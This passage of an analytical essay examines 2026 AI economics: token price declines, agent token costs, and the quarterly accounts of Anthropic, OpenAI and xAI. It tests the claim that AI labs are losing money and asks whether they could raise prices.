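*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the unadjusted median price per million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. That is a fall of roughly fourfold a year, in the middle of the range of estimates. But the median includes many small models that nobody would use for difficult work.

Estimates of how fast costs fell in the first half of 2026 depend heavily on the measure used. Zhu's index seems to support LeCun's June warning because it did not fall from January to July, although its uncertainty range runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. But CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, which uses data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that the lowest cost of reaching one particular level of ability fell from $1.22 per task in February to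 2.2 cents in August, a 56-fold drop.

Both findings can be true because CatalystNeuro, a software company, tracked the best bargain on the market, while Zhu tracked everything for sale. OpenAI's price cut for Luna probably explains part of the drop CatalystNeuro found. A customer who switches to the cheapest adequate model every month gets roughly the 56-fold drop, while one who stays with the same model pays about the same as before.

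### Whether costs fell as fast as prices

These figures are all prices, but LeCun was talking about the labs' costs. A price can fall because a lab finds a cheaper way to run its model or because its investors are covering more of the cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that their curve would look much flatter if it included the labs' losses.

Subsidies could explain much of the decline in prices over a few months, but not over several years. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If a lab had started by charging what a task cost to run, and that cost had never changed, the lab would now be covering more than 99.9% of it.

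Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the two causes. Any company with suitable chips can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to its running cost. Prices of open-weight models fell only slightly more slowly than those of closed ones, which suggests that most of the decline came from lower running costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a remaining decline of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

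Whether costs are falling fast enough also depends on what the labs charge, because a lab that halves its costs gains nothing if competition makes it halve its prices too. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American businesses using the spending platform Ramp paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents in September, a fall of 41%. To keep the same gross margin on those customers, the labs needed to cut their average serving cost per token by 41% over the same six months.

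Some of the fall came from customers switching to smaller models that cost less to serve, so it was easier to achieve than it sounds. But it shows why rapidly falling costs don't guarantee the labs a profit, since their customers may end up with most of the savings.

### The newest models cost more to run

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table shows a price increase. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the apparent progress over time was associated with higher spending per question.

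So a fixed level of ability becomes very cheap, while the best available models, which LeCun was talking about, become more expensive. By the time today's performance was cheap, the labs would be selling better and more expensive models.

This is a problem for the labs only if customers insist on the newest model, and by late summer 2026 fewer did. Roytburg reported that frontier models' share of use on Ramp fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies steered employees towards mid-range models. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core platforms, had already told Nolan in June that customers kept asking whether their agents were worth the money, and that OpenAI was responding partly by making its models more efficient.

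If a model that was the best available in the spring is still good enough for most office work in the autumn, at a fraction of the price, customers lose very little by settling for it. LeCun could reply that they settle for cheaper models because they won't pay for the best ones, which was his point.

### Why a task can cost more when tokens cost less

Users want finished tasks, not tokens, and the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it takes:

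> cost per task = cost per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

Suppose a chatbot answers a question with 100,000 tokens at $2.00 per million, which costs 20 cents. A year later, tokens cost a quarter as much, or 50 cents per million, but an agent now does the job and uses a million tokens. The task now costs 50 cents, 2.5 times as much as before.

Agents use so many tokens because they work in a loop. Rolfes describes an agent as planning, calling a tool (such as a search engine or a program that runs code), reading the result, planning again and repeating this dozens of times. At each step the model processes the whole conversation so far. If an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000 more, then by the 40th step the conversation is 83,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1.76 million tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps to 80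 raises the total to 6.72 million, nearly four times as much.

Caching removes much of this cost. If rereading a cached token costs a tenth as much as reading a new one, the 40-step task costs about as much as reading 250,000 new tokens, a saving of 86%. Agents therefore depend on good caching far more than chatbots do, so tests of Jalapeño on agent tasks would be useful, but nobody has published any.

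Failed attempts raise the cost of completing a task. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate probably understates the increase because, as Rolfes points out, a model that misunderstands a task once is likely to misunderstand it again.

Rolfes also priced a sample task of 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens. An attempt costs 60 cents with Claude Opus 4.8 and about 13 cents with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. If Opus succeeds 90% of the time and Muse Spark 75%, a finished task costs 67 cents with Opus and 17 cents with Muse Spark. But if each failure also wastes $17 of an employee's time, the cost rises to $2.56 with Opus and $5.83 with Muse Spark.

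Rolfes assumed the success rates, so the example shows only that the price of tokens can be a small part of what a task costs the customer, not that Opus is better value. Some customers might pay much more for a reliable model than for a cheap one, which weakens LeCun's claim that the best systems cost more than users will pay.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the number of tokens AI systems generate per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years, while the models themselves grew about 4,000-fold. But the tasks also became longer, from software jobs that take a person a few seconds to jobs that take a few hours. If that means from three seconds to three hours, the tasks grew 3,600-fold, and the tokens needed for each minute of human work grew only about 28-fold.

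The number of tokens needed for a given task can fall quickly. Epoch AI compared models that reached the same score on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Reaching that score took about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, which implies that each of the newer model's tokens cost nearly three times as much. The task became cheaper even though the price per token rose, the reverse of the agent example above.

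Zhu looked for a general trend in the quality-adjusted cost of completing a task but could not establish one in either direction. The data were thin because Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume the same counts applied in earlier months. The result therefore doesn't contradict the steep declines in cost that Epoch AI found for fixed benchmark scores, but it is a reason not to assume that ordinary work is getting cheaper as fast.

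Most of the growth in tokens per task seems to come from people giving AI systems longer jobs. Whether that hurts a lab depends on how it charges. A customer who pays by the token pays for the extra tokens, and the lab earns its usual margin on them, but a subscriber on a flat $20 a month pays nothing extra. In the earlier example, 50 tasks a month cost the lab $10 when a chatbot does them at 20 cents each, and $25 when an agent does them at 50 cents each. The lab therefore loses $5 a month on a subscriber who used to be profitable, even though it has cut its cost per token by three quarters.

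## What the accounts of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI show

Whether LeCun was right that "all of those companies are losing money" depends on which kind of loss he meant. OpenAI and xAI were losing billions of dollars when he spoke in June 2026. Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter but returned to a small operating loss in the next. It also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, most of it on paper.

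### What outsiders knew in June

Two days before the CNBC interview, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had spent about $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of about $13 billion. TechSpot reported an operating loss of $20.9 billion, up from $8.8 billion in 2024. OpenAI seems to have spent more than it planned. Internal documents that Fortune (2025) described the previous November put the year's spending at about $22 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same costs.

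SpaceX's public filings showed that its AI segment, which includes xAI, lost $6.4 billion in 2025, an average of $1.6 billion a quarter. It lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's figures were harder to reconcile with LeCun's warning. According to a summary in the newsletter Augment Pulse, the Wall Street Journal reported in May that Anthropic had told investors its first-quarter revenue was $4.8 billion. Anthropic projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, of $559 million. It warned that later quarters might not be profitable, because large bills for computing capacity were coming due.

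LeCun either overlooked this forecast or didn't believe it. Some doubt was reasonable. Ed Zitron, a writer known for attacking the AI industry's finances, pointed out in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* that the figures leaked while Anthropic was raising money and the quarter was only about half over. Anthropic had also expected, as recently as November 2025, to break even in 2028.

### Anthropic's first three quarters of 2026

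The forecast turned out to be too low. Anthropic's share-sale filing, which it amended on 2 November to add the third quarter, gives these results:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73bn | $11.56bn | $16.96bn |
| Operating result | −$1.67bn | +$0.97bn | −$0.57bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | about $3.4bn | about $5.6bn | $9.86bn |
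| The same cost per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |

The revenue and compute figures come from Sacra's profile of Anthropic, and the operating results from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic's first-quarter loss of about $1.67 billion is inferred from its $693 million loss in the first half of the year and its $974 million profit in the second quarter. The compute costs for the first two quarters are also inferred, from the nine-month total and Sacra's ratio for the second quarter. The first-quarter adjusted margin is the roughest number in the table because it relies on a rounded half-year adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, which Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes from The Register.

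LeCun's "all" was wrong about operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, when he said it, because Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter, though nobody outside the company could have confirmed this until October. He was right about the other recent quarters, since that was Anthropic's only profitable quarter of the past seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

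### Why the profit disappeared

Anthropic gave two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. The first was that it rented $5.0 billion of compute, about half of its compute bill for the quarter, under short-term commitments. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than the same capacity under multi-year contracts, but did not say how much more it paid. If multi-year contracts had supplied the same capacity for 11% less, Anthropic would have had no operating loss.

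A lab pays such prices when demand grows faster than it planned for and it rents chips at short notice rather than turn customers away. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic says cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure will replace the short-term capacity as it comes into use. That would lower the cost per chip but make the bill much harder to cut if demand fell, because Anthropic would be paying for the capacity for years.

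The second reason was a $2.0 billion charge for Anthropic's programme to match employees' donations to charity. The charge used no cash in the quarter and was unrelated to running a model. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Nolan also reported that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter to the third. That amount is slightly more than the operating loss, although the lower prices may have caused some of the extra use that quarter.

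### Adjusted profit and who pays for it

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin excludes non-cash charitable contributions and employee stock pay. By this measure, its profit rose from about $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.5 billion in the third, while its margin fell from 19% to 15%. The third-quarter profit is about $3.1 billion better than the official operating result. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of that difference, and stock pay presumably accounts for almost all of the remaining $1.1 billion or so.

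Leaving out the donations seems fair when the question is whether Anthropic's services pay for themselves, but leaving out stock pay is harder to defend. If a company gives an engineer $300,000 in new shares instead of cash, its bank balance doesn't change, but the investors have paid the engineer because each existing share represents a slightly smaller part of the company. Since LeCun's complaint is that investors fund the labs, a measure that excludes stock pay omits part of that funding.

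Even so, $1.1 billion is a modest subsidy for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover serving their requests, training the next models and the cash part of its wages, with money left over. Anthropic is therefore better off than the hypothetical Lab B in the first section, which covered its serving costs but needed investors to pay for research.

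Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the half-year accounts that the company is profitable. He noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion. Anthropic would have spent much more of that money if investors had been funding most of its customers' use.

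Operating cash flow excludes what a company spends on equipment. That omission matters little for a lab that rents nearly all its chips, but Anthropic is moving towards its own infrastructure and has signed about $895 billion of commitments, mostly for compute. Jay Goldberg, a Seaport Research analyst quoted by MarketWatch, thought that Anthropic had used capital efficiently so far but that the move would test this.

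### The $23.3 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of the net loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can convert the loan into ten shares, then worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $300. The company now records a liability of $300 instead of $100 and reports the $200 difference as a loss, even though it has paid no money out. When the investor converts, the liability disappears and the company issues the ten shares it expected to issue from the start.

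Anthropic's net loss was therefore so large because its value had risen so much. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that the same effect accounts for $94 billion of the company's $104 billion net loss over nine months. These losses matter to other shareholders, who end up owning less of the company as the noteholders gain. But they don't show whether Claude costs more to run than its users pay, so the $104 billion is the wrong figure to cite in support of LeCun's warning.

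### Why compute cost is not gross margin

In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. The remaining 42 cents is not necessarily its gross margin. Harrison Rolfes calculated gross margin this way for earlier quarters in the PitchBook note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), subtracting compute costs of 71 and 56 cents per dollar of revenue to get margins of 29% and 44%.

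The result may be too low, because Anthropic's compute line also covers training and research. If half of the third-quarter compute went to those, serving customers took only 29 cents of each dollar of revenue, and the margin on serving was 71%. But gross margin also deducts direct costs other than compute, such as customer support, which would lower the figure.

Sales through cloud companies also make the labs' costs harder to compare. When Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon or Google, it counts everything the customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI counts only the part it keeps from some of its partner sales, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $20, and serving the customer takes $40 of compute. The lab has $40 left under either method, but compute costs 40% of revenue under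 Anthropic's method and 50% under OpenAI's. The economist Brad DeLong noted that Anthropic benefits from its arrangement with Amazon because it can reach Amazon's customers and use Amazon's chips without signing large fixed contracts for all of that capacity.

LeCun's claim doesn't depend on the exact gross margin. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, including any used for training models. On average, it therefore charges customers well above what the compute to serve them costs.

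A company can lose money on some customers even when its average margin is positive. Rolfes estimated that heavy users who pay by the token might bring a margin of 15 to 25%, and light subscribers over 60%. He gave no estimate for heavy subscribers on a flat monthly fee, who are the most likely to be unprofitable. Sacra reports that subscriptions bring in 21% of Anthropic's revenue, so losses on some of them would have a limited effect on the whole company.

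### How the forecasts did

In a note published nine days before LeCun's interview, Rolfes predicted that Anthropic's compute would cost 56 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter, down from 71 cents in the first. If the fall continued into the third quarter, he would consider the improvement permanent. If it reversed, he would consider the second quarter "a timing artifact". The third quarter would be the test because Anthropic would then start paying full price for the capacity it rents from SpaceX.

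The cost fell to 48 cents in the second quarter, lower than he expected, and then rose to 58. By his test, the second quarter did make Anthropic's finances look better than they were. But 58 cents is still much lower than the 72 cents of the first quarter, and about what he had projected for the second.

Rolfes also warned that the projected $559 million profit excluded stock pay, so the official operating result might still be negative. Anthropic officially reported an operating profit of $974 million. If Rolfes was right that the projection excluded stock pay, the comparable figure is the adjusted profit of about $2.2 billion, nearly four times the projection.

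In July SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about the third quarter, publishing *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). The title does not specify a measure of profit. The forecast was right for adjusted profit, which reached $2.5 billion, but wrong for the official operating result, which would also have passed $1 billion without the donation charge. An outside analyst could hardly have been expected to forecast that charge.

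### Zitron's objection

Zitron's main complaint was about the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX. The full price is $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, but SpaceX charged less during the first months, the same months in which Anthropic told investors it would make a profit. Zitron, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic is profitable for a specific quarter*, called the profit "a result of accountancy rather than any improvements to its business model".

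Neither Zitron nor Rolfes knew the size of the discount, but it could easily have been big enough to explain the whole pattern without any change in the underlying business between the two quarters. If it saved Anthropic one month's full rent, $1.25 billion, then without it the second quarter's $974 million profit would have been a $276 million loss. Compute costs would have risen from 48 to 59 cents per dollar of revenue, almost exactly what Anthropic paid in the third quarter.

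It would not explain the improvement since the first quarter, when compute took 72 cents of each dollar. Rolfes had already argued this in June, writing that even if the discount accounted for half of the improvement, the other half came from busier chips and more efficient inference and would last. The third-quarter figures support him, since Anthropic's revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first quarter and the third while its compute costs grew 2.9-fold.

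The profit in Anthropic's prospectus is ordinary operating profit, after stock pay. Zitron had suspected, reasonably for a leaked number, that the company's projected profit used a non-standard measure, and he titled a May podcast episode *Anthropic Is Not Profitable Unless You Remove Its Costs*. He also argued that the leaked revenue didn't match a sworn statement by Anthropic's finance chief. The prospectus doesn't settle what that statement meant, but its first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion is close to the leaked $4.8 billion that the Journal reported.

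Zitron was right that the profit was fragile, but the business behind it had improved, contrary to what he said. The discount also complicates LeCun's claim, because for a few months SpaceX's investors may have been among those paying for people's use of Claude.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's accounts fit LeCun's description much better. OpenAI is still private, so its 2026 figures come from documents it gave to investors, which journalists obtained. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a first-quarter operating loss of $9.3 billion, including more than $2.3 billion of stock pay. The later figures are from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

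| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.7bn | $6.7bn | $10.0bn |
| Adjusted operating loss | about $7.0bn | $10.1bn | $10.9bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −122% | −150% | −109% |

An adjusted margin of −122% means that OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, before stock pay. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界 (Jinrongjie), reports that the third-quarter loss of $10.9 billion also leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay. Adding the two gives $13.5 billion, the quarter's operating loss as reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The two loss figures describe the same quarter, though they have circulated as if they conflicted.

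OpenAI's margin improved in the third quarter because revenue grew by a larger percentage than the loss. Excluding stock pay, the loss still grew in dollars, because costs rose by $4.1 billion from the second quarter while revenue rose by $3.3 billion.

OpenAI's gross margin suggests that, unlike Lab A, it does not lose money on each request. The margin rose from 33% to 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder. At 39%, serving requests cost about $3.5 billion and left $2.2 billion for other expenses. OpenAI lost money because those expenses came to about $11.5 billion.

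TechSpot lists OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue as $7.5 billion and its sales and marketing expenses as $5.7 billion. The total, $13.2 billion, nearly equals the year's revenue of $13.1 billion. This comparison doesn't depend on OpenAI's definition of gross margin, because the total is the same whichever heading includes the cost of free users. Customers therefore paid for running and selling the service, and investors paid for the remaining $20.8 billion or so of research, administration and other costs.

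OpenAI is therefore a Lab B with very high research costs. LeCun is right that investors keep it going, but on average their money pays for developing future models rather than running current ones.

### The cost of free users

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, and just under 100 million of them paid, according to 孙 (2026), in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. It gained 22 million paying users and 200 million free ones in the third quarter.

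OpenAI spent about $4 billion serving free users in 2025, a little under half of its inference costs. Sacra reports a projection that OpenAI's total inference costs would rise from $8.4 billion in 2025 to $14.1 billion in 2026. If free users account for the same share, they will cost OpenAI about $6.6 billion this year, or roughly $6 each spread over 1.1 billion people.

Advertising might cover the six dollars a year that each free user costs. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reported that OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached a run rate of $3 billion by early December, up from $1 billion in August. That is about $2.70 a year per free user. OpenAI would need slightly more than twice as much to pay for all its free users without money from subscribers or investors. At this rate of growth, it could get there fairly soon, as long as free users don't start running agents that use many times more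 tokens.

Free users account for only a small part of OpenAI's losses. If the company had served none of them in 2025 and kept all its revenue, its operating loss would have been about $17 billion instead of $21 billion.

### OpenAI's growth stalls

Lab B escapes its loss by growing, but OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing by late 2026. Its revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked.

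Two months is a short time, and revenue had risen by almost 50% in the previous quarter. OpenAI told Forlini that its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing rapidly. A run rate is also an imprecise measure. Landymore writes that OpenAI bases part of it on how much it expects customers to use its products over the coming year, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure.

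Still, a steady annual run rate of $50 billion would bring OpenAI about $12.5 billion in revenue in the fourth quarter. Its costs, excluding stock pay, rose by roughly $4.1 billion in each of the previous two quarters. If they rise by as much again, it will spend about $25 billion and lose about as much as it takes in, a ratio little better than the third quarter's.

OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, Forlini reported. According to 虎嗅网, that is 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and it expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027. If fourth-quarter revenue is about $12.5 billion, full-year revenue will be about $35 billion, and OpenAI will have burned about $1.29 for every dollar of revenue. In late 2025 it had planned on 57 cents. Cash burn differs from operating loss because it includes spending on data centres and other long-lived assets, but investors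 have to supply the money either way.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could continue at its 2026 pace for nearly three years without raising more. LeCun's "That can't go on for a very long right?" is a fair description of such a company, but OpenAI could keep going until 2029.

Anthropic's results suggest that the cost of building frontier models doesn't fully explain OpenAI's losses. In the third quarter, Anthropic's adjusted margin was 15% and OpenAI's was −109%. Their revenue figures aren't strictly comparable because they count partner sales differently, but this doesn't affect whether either company makes money. OpenAI has many more free users, which explains some of the gap. The rest must come from what it earns on paying customers and what it spends on research, staff and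 marketing.

### xAI and its tenants

LeCun called xAI "kind of a failure". His economic reason was that it can recoup the cost of its data centres only by renting them out, including to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

The size of Anthropic's rent lends some support to his remark. In a June note, PitchBook estimated that xAI's own products had a revenue run rate of $3.2 billion. Anthropic's rent is nearly five times that, at $15 billion a year. At full price, a quarter's rent is $3.75 billion, which would have turned the $2.5 billion loss of SpaceX's AI segment in the first quarter of 2026 into a $1.25 billion profit if nothing else had changed.

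Later profits in SpaceX's AI segment would not refute LeCun, because he was talking about xAI as a developer of AI. The segment could make a good return by renting out computing capacity while its own models continued to lose money.

But the same rent suggests that he was too harsh about the data centres. Rolfes reports that the deal covers more than 220,000 chips, so Anthropic pays at most about $5,700 a month for each one, or $7.80 an hour. If each chip cost $60,000, including its share of the building and power supply, the rent would repay that in less than 11 months, not counting electricity and staff. If the real cost is anywhere near this, xAI built something its competitors badly want, and renting out the chips is much better than leaving them idle.

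Renting out capacity is not necessarily a sign of failure either. Amazon and Google rent computing power to other companies, including Anthropic, and also develop their own models. But xAI built its data centres to train and run its own chatbot, Grok, and could spare 220,000 chips for a competitor, which suggests that Grok's users did not need them.

The evidence does not fully support LeCun's claim that renting out chips is the only way for xAI to recoup their cost. xAI could also sell more subscriptions and access to its models, or use the chips to train a model that sells better, but these options have not brought in nearly enough money so far. To match Anthropic's rent, xAI would have to increase the revenue from its own products almost fivefold, and it would need some of the rented chips to serve the new customers. In mid-2026, renting was the only option working on the necessary scale.

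Most of the rent is also not guaranteed, because either side can leave the contract with 90 days' notice. SpaceX will receive about $44 billion if Anthropic pays the full price from July 2026 until the contract ends in May 2029, but at any moment it can count on only about $3.75 billion. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move to other data centres would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, which gives it a reason to stay for now. But Anthropic is building up cheaper capacity under long-term contracts, and once that is ready it will have less need to rent chips from a competitor.

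Neither Lab A nor Lab B describes xAI very well. The accounts don't separate the cost of serving Grok's users from the cost of training, so it is unclear from them whether xAI sells its answers below cost. SpaceX's shareholders clearly did fund capacity that xAI's own customers were not using. Anthropic's customers now pay for part of that capacity through the price of Claude.

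## Whether the labs can raise prices

LeCun was partly right that prices were going up, since the newest AI models were getting more expensive when he spoke in June 2026. But the labs then cut prices instead of continuing to raise them. Six weeks after his warning, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest current model by 80%, and by the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic were also charging less for their best models.

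### Which prices were rising

LeCun did not say which kind of price he meant. List prices, the prices of new models, subscription terms and customers' total bills did not all move together.

List prices within a line of models were mostly steady. Anthropic had charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus since version 4.5, according to Finout (2026), a company that helps businesses track their cloud spending. Opus 4.7 kept those prices, but its new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could split the same text into more tokens than Opus 4.6's did. Finout estimates that this could raise the cost of processing the same text by up to 35%.

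The newest models cost more than their predecessors. In April OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 and $50, double the price of Opus 4.8. The cost of running Artificial Analysis's benchmarks more than doubled, for a score 5.7% higher, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. LeCun spoke nine days after that launch, so he may well have had Fable 5 in mind. Anthropic presented this price as a reduction because it was less than half that of Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use.

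Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would pay for it through usage credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity to return it to the plans. Anthropic soon had to temporarily suspend all access to the model. In late July, the strongest model on the Claude Pro plan was the cheaper Opus 5, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic's New Claude Opus 5 Nearly Matches Flagship Fable 5* (2026).

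A lab can raise the effective price of a subscription by lowering its usage limit, without changing the monthly fee. A customer who uses all 100 tasks on a $20 plan pays 20 cents per task, and would pay 40 cents if the lab cut the limit to 50. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* noted in June that Anthropic had recently added limits that frustrated many customers. The research firm expected investors to push prices up further once the company went public.

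Total bills rose the most. Most providers had moved their business customers from flat fees to usage-based billing, so work that used to cost $200 a month could cost several thousand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic*. This could happen even if the price of a token stayed the same. Flat fees had hidden how much the heaviest users consumed, and lighter users or investors had covered the difference. Usage-based billing moved that cost to the heaviest users, which is one way to do what LeCun said the labs must do.

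### Customers push back

On 11 June, a week before LeCun's interview, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was considering large price cuts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) added that the company might cut token prices if Anthropic did the same, but had not decided.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AI costs "a huge issue" for business customers and promised ways to get "more value for less spend", in remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Price Cuts as Competition With Anthropic Takes Shape*. He was talking about what customers pay, not what OpenAI spends to run its AI. His remarks are evidence against raising prices as a remedy, because customers who already object to their bills are unlikely to accept higher ones without complaint.

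In the best-known example, an Uber executive said earlier in the year that the company had already used up its 2026 budget for AI agents, according to PYMNTS, and WinBuzzer reported that Uber cut back. Running out of budget is ambiguous evidence, because it also shows that employees wanted to use the product far more than planned. PYMNTS also mentions an executive who said it was hard to connect AI's coding gains to product improvements that customers could see. That is a more serious problem for a lab that wants to raise prices, because a company that can't see the benefit has no reason to increase its budget.

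Other cases are less well documented. investingLive (2026) reported that several large companies were capping or rationing AI use, but didn't name them. A consultant told Axios (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026) that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. This is hard to believe, because Anthropic's revenue averaged about $1.6 billion a month in the first quarter and $3.9 billion in the second. One client's mistake would have made up roughly an eighth to a third of a month's revenue.

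### How far prices would have to rise

Rijo reported that Anthropic had a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion. Prices 3.3% higher would have covered the loss if customers had bought as much as before.

OpenAI was much further from breaking even. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* covered its first-quarter loss before stock pay. To break even that quarter, OpenAI needed about 2.2 times as much revenue, or 2.6 times with stock pay included. By the third quarter, it still needed 2.1 times as much without stock pay and 2.35 times with it.

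In practice some customers would use less or leave. Suppose a lab raises its prices by a fraction *p* and its customers cut their use by a fraction *q*:

> operating result = R(1 + p)(1 − q) − S(1 − q) − F

Here R is revenue before the change, S is the cost of serving customers and F is all other costs, including training and research. Anthropic does not publish S, so this example again assumes that half of its third-quarter compute bill, or $4.93 billion, went on serving customers.

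| Change to Anthropic's third quarter | Revenue | Serving cost | Other costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $16.96bn | $4.93bn | $12.60bn | −$0.57bn |
| Prices rise 10%, use falls 5% | $17.72bn | $4.68bn | $12.60bn | +$0.44bn |
| Prices rise 10%, use falls 20% | $14.92bn | $3.94bn | $12.60bn | −$1.62bn |

The same 10% rise produces a profit in one case and nearly triples the loss in the other. A price rise of *p* helps if use falls by less than *p* ÷ (*m* + *p*), where *m* is the gross margin. At the 71% margin assumed here for Anthropic, a 10% rise helps if use falls by less than about 12%.

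A lab with a lower margin can lose more use before a price rise stops helping, because each lost request earned it less. At The Decoder's figure of 39% for OpenAI's first-quarter margin, a 10% rise would help as long as OpenAI lost less than about 20% of its use. But a rise could help OpenAI without making it profitable. If it had doubled every price in the first quarter and lost no customers, it would still have had an operating loss of $3.6 billion. If it had tripled them, it would have needed to keep at least 85% of its use to break even. In practice it would have needed to keep more, because its serving costs include free users, who would stay and cost just as much after paying customers left.

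Long-term compute contracts make price rises riskier. The formula also assumes that a lab stops paying for compute it no longer needs. Anthropic can do that with chips it rents for short periods, but not with chips under multi-year contracts. If its total serving cost didn't fall when use did, a 9% drop in use, rather than 12%, would be enough to cancel out the gain from a 10% price rise.

Budget caps create a different problem, because a company that has capped its spending at $1 million will respond to a 10% price rise by buying 9% less, leaving the lab's revenue from it unchanged. The lab still saves the cost of serving that 9%. In the Anthropic example, if every customer behaved this way, the saving would be about $450 million, or most of the operating loss. Raising prices on capped customers can therefore work, but only by reducing the lab's costs.

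### The price cuts that followed

No frontier lab tried charging much more for an existing model. Most of the table below comes from a timeline of June to September prices that Woolf (2026) compiled in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. The April and November prices come from gentic.news and the labs' own pages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
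|---|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI launches GPT-5.5 at double GPT-5.4's price | $5 / $30 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 at double Opus 4.8's price | $10 / $50 |
| 30 June | Anthropic launches Sonnet 5 at a temporary low price | $2 / $10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Opus 5 at Opus 4.8's price | $5 / $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% | from $1 / $6 to $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes Sonnet 5's low price permanent | $2 / $10 |
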